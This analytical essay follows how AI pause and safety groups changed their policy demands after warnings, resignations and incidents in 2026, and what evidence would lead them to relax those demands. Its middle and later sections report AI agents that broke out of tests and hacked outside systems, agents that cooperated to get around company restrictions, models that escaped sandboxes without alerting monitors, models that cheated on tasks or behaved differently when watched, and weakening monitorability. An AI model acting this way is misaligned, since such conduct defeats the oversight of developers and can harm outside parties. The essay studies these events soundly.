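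Shifts in support between groups help the field adapt only if donors, volunteers and politicians follow the evidence better than the groups do. CAIP's closure removed a detailed licensing proposal from Washington, although nobody had shown that licensing was a bad idea. People may also be slower to leave a pause group after reassuring research than to join one after a frightening incident, which would make the field adapt better to signs of danger than to signs of safety.

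Mistaken groups can lose support to more accurate ones only if the groups have different demands and separate reputations. One reader of MIRI's announcement worried that an error by MIRI could discredit everyone who calls for a pause, including people with better reasons. If outsiders lump the groups together, one group's mistake hurts the whole field.

Expert-led groups have so far changed their activities more than mass movements have, but they haven't shown a greater willingness to follow evidence. MIRI and ControlAI have remade their programs, while PauseAI has asked for a pause since 2023. Yet CAIP, which was also expert-led, kept its main bill until it closed. The clearest evidence-driven revision since 2023 was PauseAI's, when it gave up on summits as the route to a treaty. The groups are also becoming harder to classify, since MIRI now puts public communication ahead of research and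 ControlAI helps tens of thousands of people write to their representatives. With so few groups to compare, and no case of an AI group relaxing its demand because of reassuring evidence, whether a group is expert-led is at best a weak predictor of revision.

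## How did the groups respond to the warnings and incidents of 2026?

AI safety groups received a lot of alarming news at about the same time, between July and November 2026, so their demands before and after can be compared. If a group's funding, membership or theory of change affects how it responds to evidence of danger, groups that differ in these ways should have responded differently. The comparison is rough because public attention, admissions by company leaders and a bill in Congress came at the same time as the news about AI, and any of these could have changed a group's demands.

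### The sequence of events

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, quotes its request that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

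During the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into computers outside the companies that ran them. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) mentions agents that hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged such breaches. His office also said that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and cooperated to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders was promoting a bill and had a reason to pick the most frightening details, but the companies had admitted to the breaches themselves.

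Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced that bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported. He also proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported "pacing" but said it did not mean stopping, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according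 to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

The subject then reached the United Nations. On 21 September, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries jointly declared that humans must remain in control of AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the text of the declaration published by the President of the Republic of Finland, refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. The groups made most of their new demands in the following eight days.

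### Groups that already wanted a halt

PauseAI, MIRI and ControlAI had been asking for a pause or a ban before the summer, and none of them is known to have changed its main demand by December. MIRI (2026) wrote in May that the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods was catastrophe, and pointed to its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. On the front page of its website, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI asks for a ban on developing such systems.

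These groups had little reason to change their demands. They had predicted that companies would struggle to control their systems, and agents escaping from a test fitted that prediction. A group that already wants a worldwide ban also can't ask for much more, though it could still have revised the details. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have prevented the breach. PauseAI's older proposals already covered training as well as deployment, so they needed less revision.

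The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement made no demand, may have moved further by taking up the Team Human pledge for a global slowdown. It is unclear whether the center did so before or after the summer's events.

### FLI's demands at the United Nations and after

FLI was much busier. On 24 September its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that every country should immediately adopt four measures:

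- licenses that require AI companies to guarantee their systems are safe and controllable, both before development and before release
- liability for AI companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
- a halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement (AI doing much of the work of building its successors)
- exclusion from a country's market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements

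Aguirre drew on the summer's evidence in his argument, citing systems that were "escaping containment and committing crimes". That evidence may have made FLI's demands more urgent, but it did not prompt them. FLI had supported licensing in 2023, and its March 2026 declaration already included criminal penalties for executives and opposition to self-improving AI.

Market exclusion seems to be the newest item, and it suits a United Nations audience because most member states have no frontier AI company to license, but any of them can stop a foreign company from selling in its market. Aguirre also left out FLI's main 2025 demand, a prohibition on superintelligence. FLI may have considered a halt to recursive self-improvement a more practical way to get the same result, since it would block the fastest route to superintelligence.

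Four days later FLI softened its wording. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026) asked countries to press companies to "immediately limit" recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. A limit is weaker than a halt, but no new evidence had emerged in those four days that self-improving AI was safer. Brakel was repeating a request by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, and FLI had also signed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which used the word "limit" too. FLI therefore seems to have changed its wording to match its allies'.

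Brakel also asked governments not to shield AI companies from liability, and to invest in hardware that would let China and the United States check each other's compliance with a future agreement. Both requests were responses to political developments. Amodei and Altman had proposed on-site inspectors, and world leaders had called for an international institution. FLI wanted to make sure that companies did not gain legal protection in the process.

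The Future of Life Institute (FLI) turned against Anthropic in November, although Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown. In June, when Anthropic first urged companies to consider a slowdown, FLI (2026) had written that it was ready "to work with anyone who agrees". By 18 November, Aguirre and Max Tegmark had signed a statement that called for curbing Anthropic's political influence. *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (FLI, 2026) quotes Aguirre as saying that Anthropic should "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and push for laws that would make its competitors do the same.

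FLI did have new evidence by then. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had reported that AI was nearly doubling the speed of Anthropic's development work. Anthropic had disclosed in its stock-market filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code. Both findings bear directly on recursive self-improvement and fit a demand to stop it. However, FLI had opposed self-improving AI since March, so its demand predated the November evidence, which strengthened its argument and probably influenced its choice of target.

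### Expert-led groups choose a specific limit

AI Safety Connect published its statement on 24 September with CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, and The Future Society, a think tank. Twenty-two organizations, most of them expert-led, had signed it by 28 September. They asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it could be done safely, and to set a common threshold that independent experts would verify.

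CeSIA and The Future Society had helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines a year earlier. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. With three months left and no agreement, the two groups concentrated on one danger, AI that improves itself. Their main stated reason was that such AI would widen the gap between the technology and the institutions meant to control it. They added that the companies themselves were warning about this.

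Parts of the new request matched what had gone wrong over the summer. The signatories wanted developers to show that their most capable systems were safe even when used only inside the company. They also wanted companies to report and investigate serious incidents quickly, which would have helped when OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing. Experts had proposed both measures before the incidents, but the incidents were a good reason to put them near the top of a short list. Doing so came closer to revising demands in response to evidence than anything FLI did that week.

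### Campaigners on present harms ask for a moratorium

The largest change came from organizations that had mostly worked on other problems. On 29 September a coalition demanded an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* puts the number of signatories above 60, including individuals. The text is reproduced in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), published by Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian organization that campaigns for press freedom and access to government records. That focus makes it an unusual ally for groups worried about human extinction.

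The signatories said they had worked on digital rights, labor rights, racial justice and the environment, documented the harms of AI in those fields, and "called for binding regulation". They linked to a joint statement on AI in warfare as an example of their earlier warnings. A moratorium goes considerably further than regulation, so by their own account they had strengthened their demand. They kept their older concerns, including fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs, and added that experts considered advanced AI a possible threat to humanity's existence.

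Articles published by the Business and Human Rights Centre, which publicized the statement, suggest how suddenly the subject changed. In July and August they covered delivery riders and the effects of data centers. On 30 September the Centre published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. The Centre publishes authors from across its movement, so the title does not establish the Centre's own view.

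The signatories gave two reasons for the stronger demand. First, developers at some of the largest AI companies now accepted the need to slow down, which the signatories called "a significant admission". Second, voluntary commitments had failed, because companies went back to accelerating development after each warning.

The change meets three parts of the test for evidence-driven revision fairly well. The admissions came before the demand, the signatories cited them, and evidence that developers are losing control supports more restriction. The demand also echoes Amodei's wording. He had written that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", and the signatories' conditions for lifting the moratorium included a ban on self-improvement "that could outrun our ability to contain it". The case is weaker on the fourth part, whether other causes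 explain the change as well, because a moratorium had just become much easier to ask for.

It is also unclear how much the organizations changed, since a group can sign a joint statement with little effort and then return to its usual work. If the signatories still press for a moratorium after press coverage fades, the demand will look more like a settled position.

### A walkout, a bill and a refusal

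American campaigners made a similar move. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people to walk out on 20 October and named 18 partner organizations. The partners included Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race, which were founded to oppose dangerous AI, but most had other causes. The Sunrise Movement campaigns on climate change. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had pressed for laws against election deepfakes, and members of National Nurses United had protested in 2024 against hospitals' use of untested AI. The organizers borrowed the word "freeze" from the campaign against nuclear weapons and reminded readers of the crowd at its 1982 rally in New York.

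Partnering in a walkout is weaker evidence of a changed demand than a policy statement, but Food & Water Watch, another partner, also put a new demand in writing. In December 2025 it was one of more than 230 environmental groups that asked Congress for a moratorium on new data centers, mainly because of the electricity and water they use. Food & Water Watch's autumn 2026 petition, *Congress*, asks for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. It cites scientists who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10%.

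This petition seems to respond to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act more than to evidence. Its two requests are the act's two main provisions, and its purpose is to get the act passed. It gives bill numbers, which the act did not yet have on 23 September, so the petition came after the bill. The figure of more than 10% resembles a personal estimate that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had published on 8 September. One researcher's estimate is a good reason to pay attention, but it does not show that Sanders's combination of a ban and a pause is the right response. Food & Water Watch did not have to abandon any position to support the bill, because it already opposed new data centers and the bill would reduce the need for them.

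Other groups did not change their demands to match the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Three weeks earlier its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had urged the American and Chinese presidents to agree on an enforceable deal, and the Alliance continued to seek one. PauseAI would face an awkward choice over the bill because it would begin with a pause in the United States alone, which PauseAI no longer asks for.

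By early December, Congress also had narrower proposals for a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. These proposals were close to the licensing FLI had already requested, so FLI could support one without changing its demand.

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, did not call for a moratorium in response to the same news. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*, published on 14 September 2026, its director, Evan Greer, called instead for "strict regulation" to address existing harm and prevent future harm. Greer accepted the companies' word that their technology was dangerous, and wrote that unregulated AI threatened human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself". The group thus widened its argument much as the moratorium's supporters did. Greer also worried that lawmakers might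 write rules that damaged open-source AI or entrenched the largest companies.

### Was it the evidence or the opportunity?

The summer's breaches provided new information about AI, while the bill, the UN meetings and the approaching midterm elections created political openings. Sanders spoke candidly about the elections six weeks before the vote, saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The admissions by company leaders were both new information and a political opening, because the leaders had inside knowledge and their admissions made it respectable to demand a slowdown.

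Insiders' statements about the risk appear to have moved these organizations more than the incidents did. The dates support this a little. OpenAI's breaches were public by July or August, but the demands for a moratorium came in late September, about two weeks after Amodei and Altman spoke. The coalition's signatories gave the admissions as a reason and did not mention the breaches. Irreplaceable made its case with seven quotations from between 3 and 14 September, five by current or former employees of AI companies and two by senators. This is understandable, since anyone can understand a researcher who says that AI might kill everyone, while a nurses' union has no staff who can judge a report on an escaped AI agent.

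How much the insiders' statements should count depends on how likely they would be to say the same things if the danger were small. Suppose a campaigner thinks there is a 20% chance that companies are close to losing control of their systems. If executives would call for a slowdown 60% of the time when this is true and 5% of the time when it is false, their call should raise the estimate to 75%. But if commercial reasons would lead them to make the same call 50% of the time when it is false, the estimate should rise only to 23%. Greer and the moratorium's supporters disagree partly about how far to trust executives, though Greer took the danger seriously anyway.

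A resignation is more persuasive than an essay because the person gives up a job. But the leading companies employ thousands of people, so one employee could resign in alarm even if most of Coxon's colleagues were confident. The July statement is better evidence of opinion inside the companies because many people signed it, but it was mild enough to attract people who did not want a slowdown.

The opportunity was also uneven, because officials and reporters were paying attention but large crowds did not turn out at once. On 17 September, five days after Amodei's call, about two dozen people attended a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco, which Torrez (2026) covered in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Around the same time, Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) examined why so few Germans who worried about AI were protesting. If mobilizing groups had wanted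 to recruit at that moment, alliances with unions and climate groups would have looked more promising than another small protest. That would explain the October walkout even if the groups had not changed their minds about AI.

### The suspicion that alarm serves the companies

Some critics thought that AI companies gained from frightening people. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported doubts about the company's warning. Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who proposed testing a company's sincerity by whether it kept its strongest model out of its own frontier research while letting everyone else use it, which he said could slow self-improvement. He argued that Anthropic had done the reverse, which would increase its power over rivals. Howard himself did not want a slowdown and thought the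 technology should be open to as many people as possible.

Tegmark complained that Anthropic warned the public about uncontrollable systems while telling prospective investors that recursive self-improvement was a competitive advantage. Both messages can be true, because a technology can be profitable and dangerous. But a company about to sell shares benefits when people believe its product is extraordinarily powerful.

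The July statement gives these critics some support, since nearly half of the first-day signatories worked at Anthropic. But hundreds of signatories worked for its competitors, and Coxon accused Anthropic along with OpenAI. Zuckerberg's opposition would also be hard to explain if fear simply helped the industry, although a suspicious reader could answer that Meta was behind and a slowdown would favor whoever was ahead.

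Whether the companies benefit from a group's warning depends more on what the group demands than on the warning itself. Voluntary pacing, with inspectors invited by the companies, might protect the leading companies from rivals and lawsuits. A halt to new training could also protect them if they kept selling their existing models. The 29 September coalition also asked for an end to sales and investment, which no frontier company would want. FLI's opposition to a liability shield also went against the companies' interests. The expert-led signatories came closest to the companies' own ideas, because they proposed to build a common threshold from limits the companies had already set. They guarded against capture by insisting that auditors choose what to test and publish the results independently.

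### Funding, membership and theory of change

The table compares the groups' demands before July with those they made between September and November.

| Group | Before July 2026 | September to November | Funding | Membership | Theory of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLI | Prohibition on superintelligence, among many principles | Licensing, liability, market exclusion, and a halt to or limit on self-improvement | Large endowment | None, but many people sign its letters | Broad coalitions and advice to governments |
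| PauseAI | International pause | No known change | Small grants and gifts | Volunteers who joined for a pause | Public pressure for a treaty |
| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence | No known change | Donations | Supporters who write to lawmakers | Briefings backed by constituents |
| MIRI | International halt | No known change | Donations and reserves | None | Research, treaty drafting and public argument |
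| CeSIA and The Future Society | International red lines | Verified limit on self-improvement | Mostly grants | None | Advice to officials |
| Signatories of the 29 September statement | Binding regulation | Immediate moratorium | Varies | Varies | Legal work, reports and campaigns |
| Food & Water Watch | Moratorium on data centers | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Donations and grants | People who joined over food, water and energy | Public pressure on lawmakers |
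| Fight for the Future | Limits on AI in surveillance and warfare | Strict regulation | Donations and grants | Online supporters | Public pressure on lawmakers |

Funding does not predict how these groups responded. FLI has a large endowment and PauseAI was running out of money, yet neither changed its demands much from the spring. Food & Water Watch and Fight for the Future both rely on donors who mostly gave for other causes, but only one of the two groups backed a ban. The theory that funders hold groups back applies best when a new demand would cost the funder money, and none of these changes clearly would have. An organization funded by AI companies or their employees would have been a better test.

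The newcomers may have found it easier to change because their members had joined for other reasons. A nurse who joined a union, or a farmer who joined Food & Water Watch, did not have to give up a belief when the organization took a position on superintelligence, and could ignore the new position. By contrast, Benjamin Schmidt, the German activist in the Walsroder Zeitung's report, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign about AI. But the news of 2026 only confirmed the fears of people like him, so it did not test whether people who identify with a cause resist evidence against it.

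A group's theory of change was a better predictor of the form its new demand took. The mostly expert-led groups around AI Safety Connect asked for a verified limit, independent auditors and rules for reporting incidents, all of which an official could work on. The groups behind the walkout asked for a freeze, which is simple enough for a protest slogan. There are exceptions on both sides. MIRI drafts treaties but wants a full halt, while Fight for the Future mobilizes the public but asked for regulation.

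A group's starting point probably mattered more than any of the three predictors. Organizations that had asked for regulation could move to demanding a moratorium, while PauseAI and MIRI were already asking for close to the strictest measures. AI safety groups therefore had less room to toughen their demands in response to the evidence, so a count of changes over these months would make them look less flexible than human rights and environmental groups.

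The newcomers are also in the comparison because they changed, so it cannot show how often such groups respond to evidence. Thousands of organizations that work on rights, labor or the environment heard about the same breaches and resignations in September, and those that continued their usual campaigns were left out because they had no change to record. The comparison also cannot show how any of the groups would respond to good news, because there was so little of it in these months.

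## What evidence would lead a pause campaign to relax its demand?

AI campaigns have had little reassuring evidence to respond to, so their published exit conditions are the best guide to how they would treat it. The four main conditions all depend partly on political decisions, so safety research alone would not satisfy any of them.

### What the exit conditions require

| Demand | Who would decide | What they would measure | Could any result satisfy it? |
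| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI's pause (2024 proposal) | Not specified | "Guaranteed" safety and democratic control | Only something close to a proof, plus an agreement on who controls the system |
| FLI's prohibition on superintelligence (2025) | Scientists and the public | Expert opinion and polls | Yes, if most experts and voters were persuaded |
| The civil society moratorium (September 2026) | Governments, regulators and independent assessors | Laws, certificates and company disclosures | Yes, mostly through legislation |
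| MIRI's international halt | World leaders | A long record of solved alignment problems, expert consensus and new institutions | Yes, but perhaps not for decades |

PauseAI has the strictest wording. Its October 2024 proposal asks for a pause "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control", but does not explain who "we" are. An international agency would approve training runs and hold regular meetings about safety research, but PauseAI gives it no test to apply and describes no discovery that would end the pause. It also says that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case governments should never allow the training of such systems. Even a flawless safety method would not be enough, because PauseAI thinks a superintelligence is too powerful for any single company or country to control.

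FLI's 2025 statement requires "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in". This condition is easier to meet than PauseAI's, because a few prominent dissenters could not block a broad consensus and pollsters can measure public support. But FLI names nobody who could declare that scientists agree. The statement also requires that development "will be done" safely, so scientists would have to predict how companies will behave. The Pro-Human declaration, reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, requires only that it "can be done" safely, which is a technical question. The declaration's ban on self-improving AI has no exit condition.

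The September 2026 coalition set five conditions, which Media Rights Agenda published:

- independent certification of advanced models, including ways to contain them and shut them down
- disclosure of safety spending, incidents and failed tests
- a legal duty to prevent harm to human rights and the environment
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

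Governments could meet most of these conditions by passing laws, even if AI systems had not become any safer, and a company that had solved alignment would still have to wait for those laws.

MIRI's researchers suggest several conditions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* but leave the details open. They want an alignment field that has solved problems for years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global project to build the technology. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

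A related draft treaty has unlimited duration and no exit condition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under the draft, a council of 15 countries could change the limits on training compute by majority vote, and an agency would test permitted models to see whether the limits needed revising. The council could therefore loosen the limits fairly easily after good test results, but lifting the ban would take the agreement of every member country. Because the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, the ban would cover even a system that had this ability but would never use it.

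Vague exit conditions are normal in international agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that named criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Finke wants a condition to track the real danger and be easy to check, but thinks these aims usually conflict. A fixed time limit is easy to check but doesn't track the risk. Progress in safety research tracks the risk better, but people can argue about whether there has been enough.

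A test with a clear result can also be too easy to pass. Finke describes an experiment in which Zou and colleagues paid testers to try to make an AI system produce harmful output. The testers spent 3,000 hours in total, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When an open challenge let anyone try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A campaign that had made the earlier result its condition for relaxing its demand would have done so because of a safeguard that soon failed.

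The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, carried out a small pause with conditions it could check. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It stopped its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made the changes by 1 October and could resume most testing. AISI could finish quickly because its conditions concerned its own precautions. It did not have to show that the agents had become trustworthy, as PauseAI and MIRI want developers to do.

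### How strong would the evidence have to be?

Suppose a group supports a pause whenever it puts the probability of an AI catastrophe above 1%. The evidence it needs to drop that demand depends on its starting estimate. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that a catastrophe happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the group starts at 10%, its odds are 1 to 9. To reach 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, it needs evidence that divides its odds by 11.

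Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence that would do this:

new odds of catastrophe = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AI is unsafe ÷ chance of the evidence if AI is safe)

The group needs evidence that is 11 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not. A group that starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so it needs evidence that is 891 times as likely (9 × 99).

| Starting probability | Starting odds | Strength of evidence needed to reach 1% | Probability after a study 11 times likelier if AI is safe |
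| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 5.2 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 11 | 1% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 99 | 8% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 891 | 45% |

Two honest groups can thus respond differently to the same study. If one starts at 10% and the other at 90%, a study of strength 11 takes them to 1% and 45%. The more worried group has given the study as much weight as the other group, but it still has good reason to keep its demand. An outsider who saw only the unchanged demand might think the group had ignored the study. Three independent studies of that strength would take the more worried group from 90% to 0.7%. Studies that share a method or a flaw are not independent and count for less.

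Groups can also disagree about how strong a study's evidence is. Suppose auditors search a new model for hidden goals and find none. In earlier trials, they cleared 95% of harmless models and 5% of models that researchers had trained to hide a goal, so a clean result is 19 times as likely for a harmless model. A group that applies those rates to the new model would lower its estimate of the probability that the model has a hidden goal from 10% to 0.6%. Another group that also starts at 10% might think that a very capable model with a hidden goal could fool the auditors 60% of the time. That group would consider a clean result only 1.6 times as likely for a harmless model, and would lower its estimate to 6.6%. More trials of the auditors on models that are better at hiding their goals could narrow this disagreement.

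### What the 1% rule leaves out

The 1% threshold is a choice, and people choose very different ones. In one online exchange about PauseAI's protests, a supporter of the group accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new generation of model, while a skeptic would have backed a pause only above about 1 in 3. Someone who starts with a 10% estimate of the risk needs evidence of strength 1,111 to reach the supporter's threshold, but is already below the skeptic's.

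The rule also leaves out the deaths that delay could cause. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 60 million preventable deaths. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. These figures are close enough that a modest change in either assumption could reverse the choice, though extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. MIRI's researchers accept that their halt would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing toward superintelligence is worse.

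A pause might also fail, and PauseAI's own proposal warns that a badly implemented one can backfire. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a pause, 4% with a pause that countries honor, and 13% with one that collapses because secret projects take fewer precautions. If a pause has a 50% chance of holding, the overall risk is 8.5%, so the pause is worth having. If it has only a 25% chance, the risk rises to 10.75%, which is worse than having no pause. The group should then drop its demand or change it to something more likely to hold, even though AI has become no safer.

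### What the findings of late 2026 bear on

A finding can therefore matter to a pause campaign if it bears on how fast AI is progressing, how reliable alignment is, how well models can be monitored, or how feasible a pause is. The findings of late 2026 were mixed on all four.

The most reassuring evidence about the pace of AI progress came from Epoch AI's October study *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If models are still this poor at inventing methods, recursive self-improvement is probably further away. But METR's finding that AI had nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's development work suggests that models can speed up research without having the best ideas.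 Slower progress would give safety researchers more time, but it would not show that they will succeed.

Evidence about alignment differs greatly between companies. In early December, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The lowest rate suggests that a developer can train a very capable agent to follow the rules nearly all the time. It also gives some support to a milder demand, such as a law requiring every company to meet the standard of the best one. However, AISI wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "Alignment is not solved." Cheating on a task is also very different from trying to seize power, and a low rate in tests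 does not guarantee good behavior in situations the tests left out.

That judgment introduced worrying findings about monitoring. Developers commonly use one AI model to check another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

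The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The site also reports that AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a model can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without alerting the monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

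Some details of the experiment are less alarming. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was also testing a version without its usual safeguards. Although the monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning, it caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

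Weaker monitoring also makes good alignment results less convincing. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. If an unsafe model can recognize a test and behave well during it, a low cheating rate is only weak evidence that a model is safe. A campaign that gives Gray Swan's best results little weight for this reason is consistent if it also accepts that such results should count for more when monitoring improves.

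Findings about feasibility can leave it unclear how a campaign should change its demand. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which two AI powers hold back development but keep adding computing capacity, which would let a country that cheated catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. In the paper's example, the catch-up time starts at 12 months, falls below the critical value for a voluntary agreement after 18.9 months, and reaches 5.74 months after two years. This is a serious problem for a long pause that doesn't limit computing capacity. A campaign could respond by asking for a shorter pause, which would relax its demand, or by adding limits on chips, which would strengthen it.

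Better algorithms cause a similar problem. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, inspectors would have to look for training runs 243 times smaller. This trend could support the case for a pause, because it makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, or the case against one, because it makes a pause harder to enforce. MIRI proposes restricting research on algorithms too.

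The news about political support was better. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) counted 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies among the signatories of the July statement on pacing AI. Their cooperation would make a pause easier to verify. But Pielemeier also compared the statement with three other recent letters on AI governance and found that relatively few people had signed more than one of the four, which he took as a sign of poor coordination.

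### The plateau of August 2025

PauseAI had already faced a small test of how it treats evidence of slower progress. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some people thought it improved so little on earlier models that AI had reached a plateau. In the newsletter that dropped "temporary", PauseAI responded by citing GPT-5's time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. PauseAI called the result, just over two hours, "right on trend" with a doubling every seven months, and noted that the doubling time might have shortened to four months.

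This was a fair reply. METR had published its trend before GPT-5 came out, so GPT-5 could have fallen below it. PauseAI also chose a measure that bears directly on the claim it was answering. But PauseAI covered the matter in one item in a list of other news, and did not discuss what it would have done if the trend had flattened.

PauseAI would probably have kept its demand. In the same issue, it explained that its position did not depend on how difficult anyone thought alignment was, and that companies should not race to build more powerful AI while the problem remained unsolved. A plateau does not solve alignment, so it would not meet the exit condition. It would make a pause less urgent, but companies would also lose less by stopping. PauseAI could therefore have argued for a pause whether GPT-5 was above the trend or below it. The episode shows that the group will check a factual claim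 against data, but it did not test whether the group would change its demand.

### Have campaigners faced strong reassuring evidence?

The pace of AI progress has not given pause campaigns a reason to relax their demand. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

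A campaign that had relaxed its demand in 2025 because it believed AI progress was plateauing would have been proved wrong within a year. But Todd's scores concern capabilities and revenue, not harm. Someone could have predicted the progress perfectly and still expected alignment to be easy. Campaigners who foresaw fast progress deserve some credit as forecasters, but their accuracy only indirectly supports their estimates of catastrophic risk.

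The evidence about safety has been too mixed to severely test whether any group would relax its demand. Suppose a group starts with a 10% estimate that AI is unsafe and judges the Epoch AI and Gray Swan results, taken together, to be three times as likely if AI is safe. Its estimate falls to 3.6%. If it then judges AISI's findings on monitoring to be twice as likely if AI is unsafe, its estimate rises to 6.9%. That is lower than at the start but still above its 1% threshold, so the group should keep its demand, and an observer could not distinguish it from a group that had read none of the studies.

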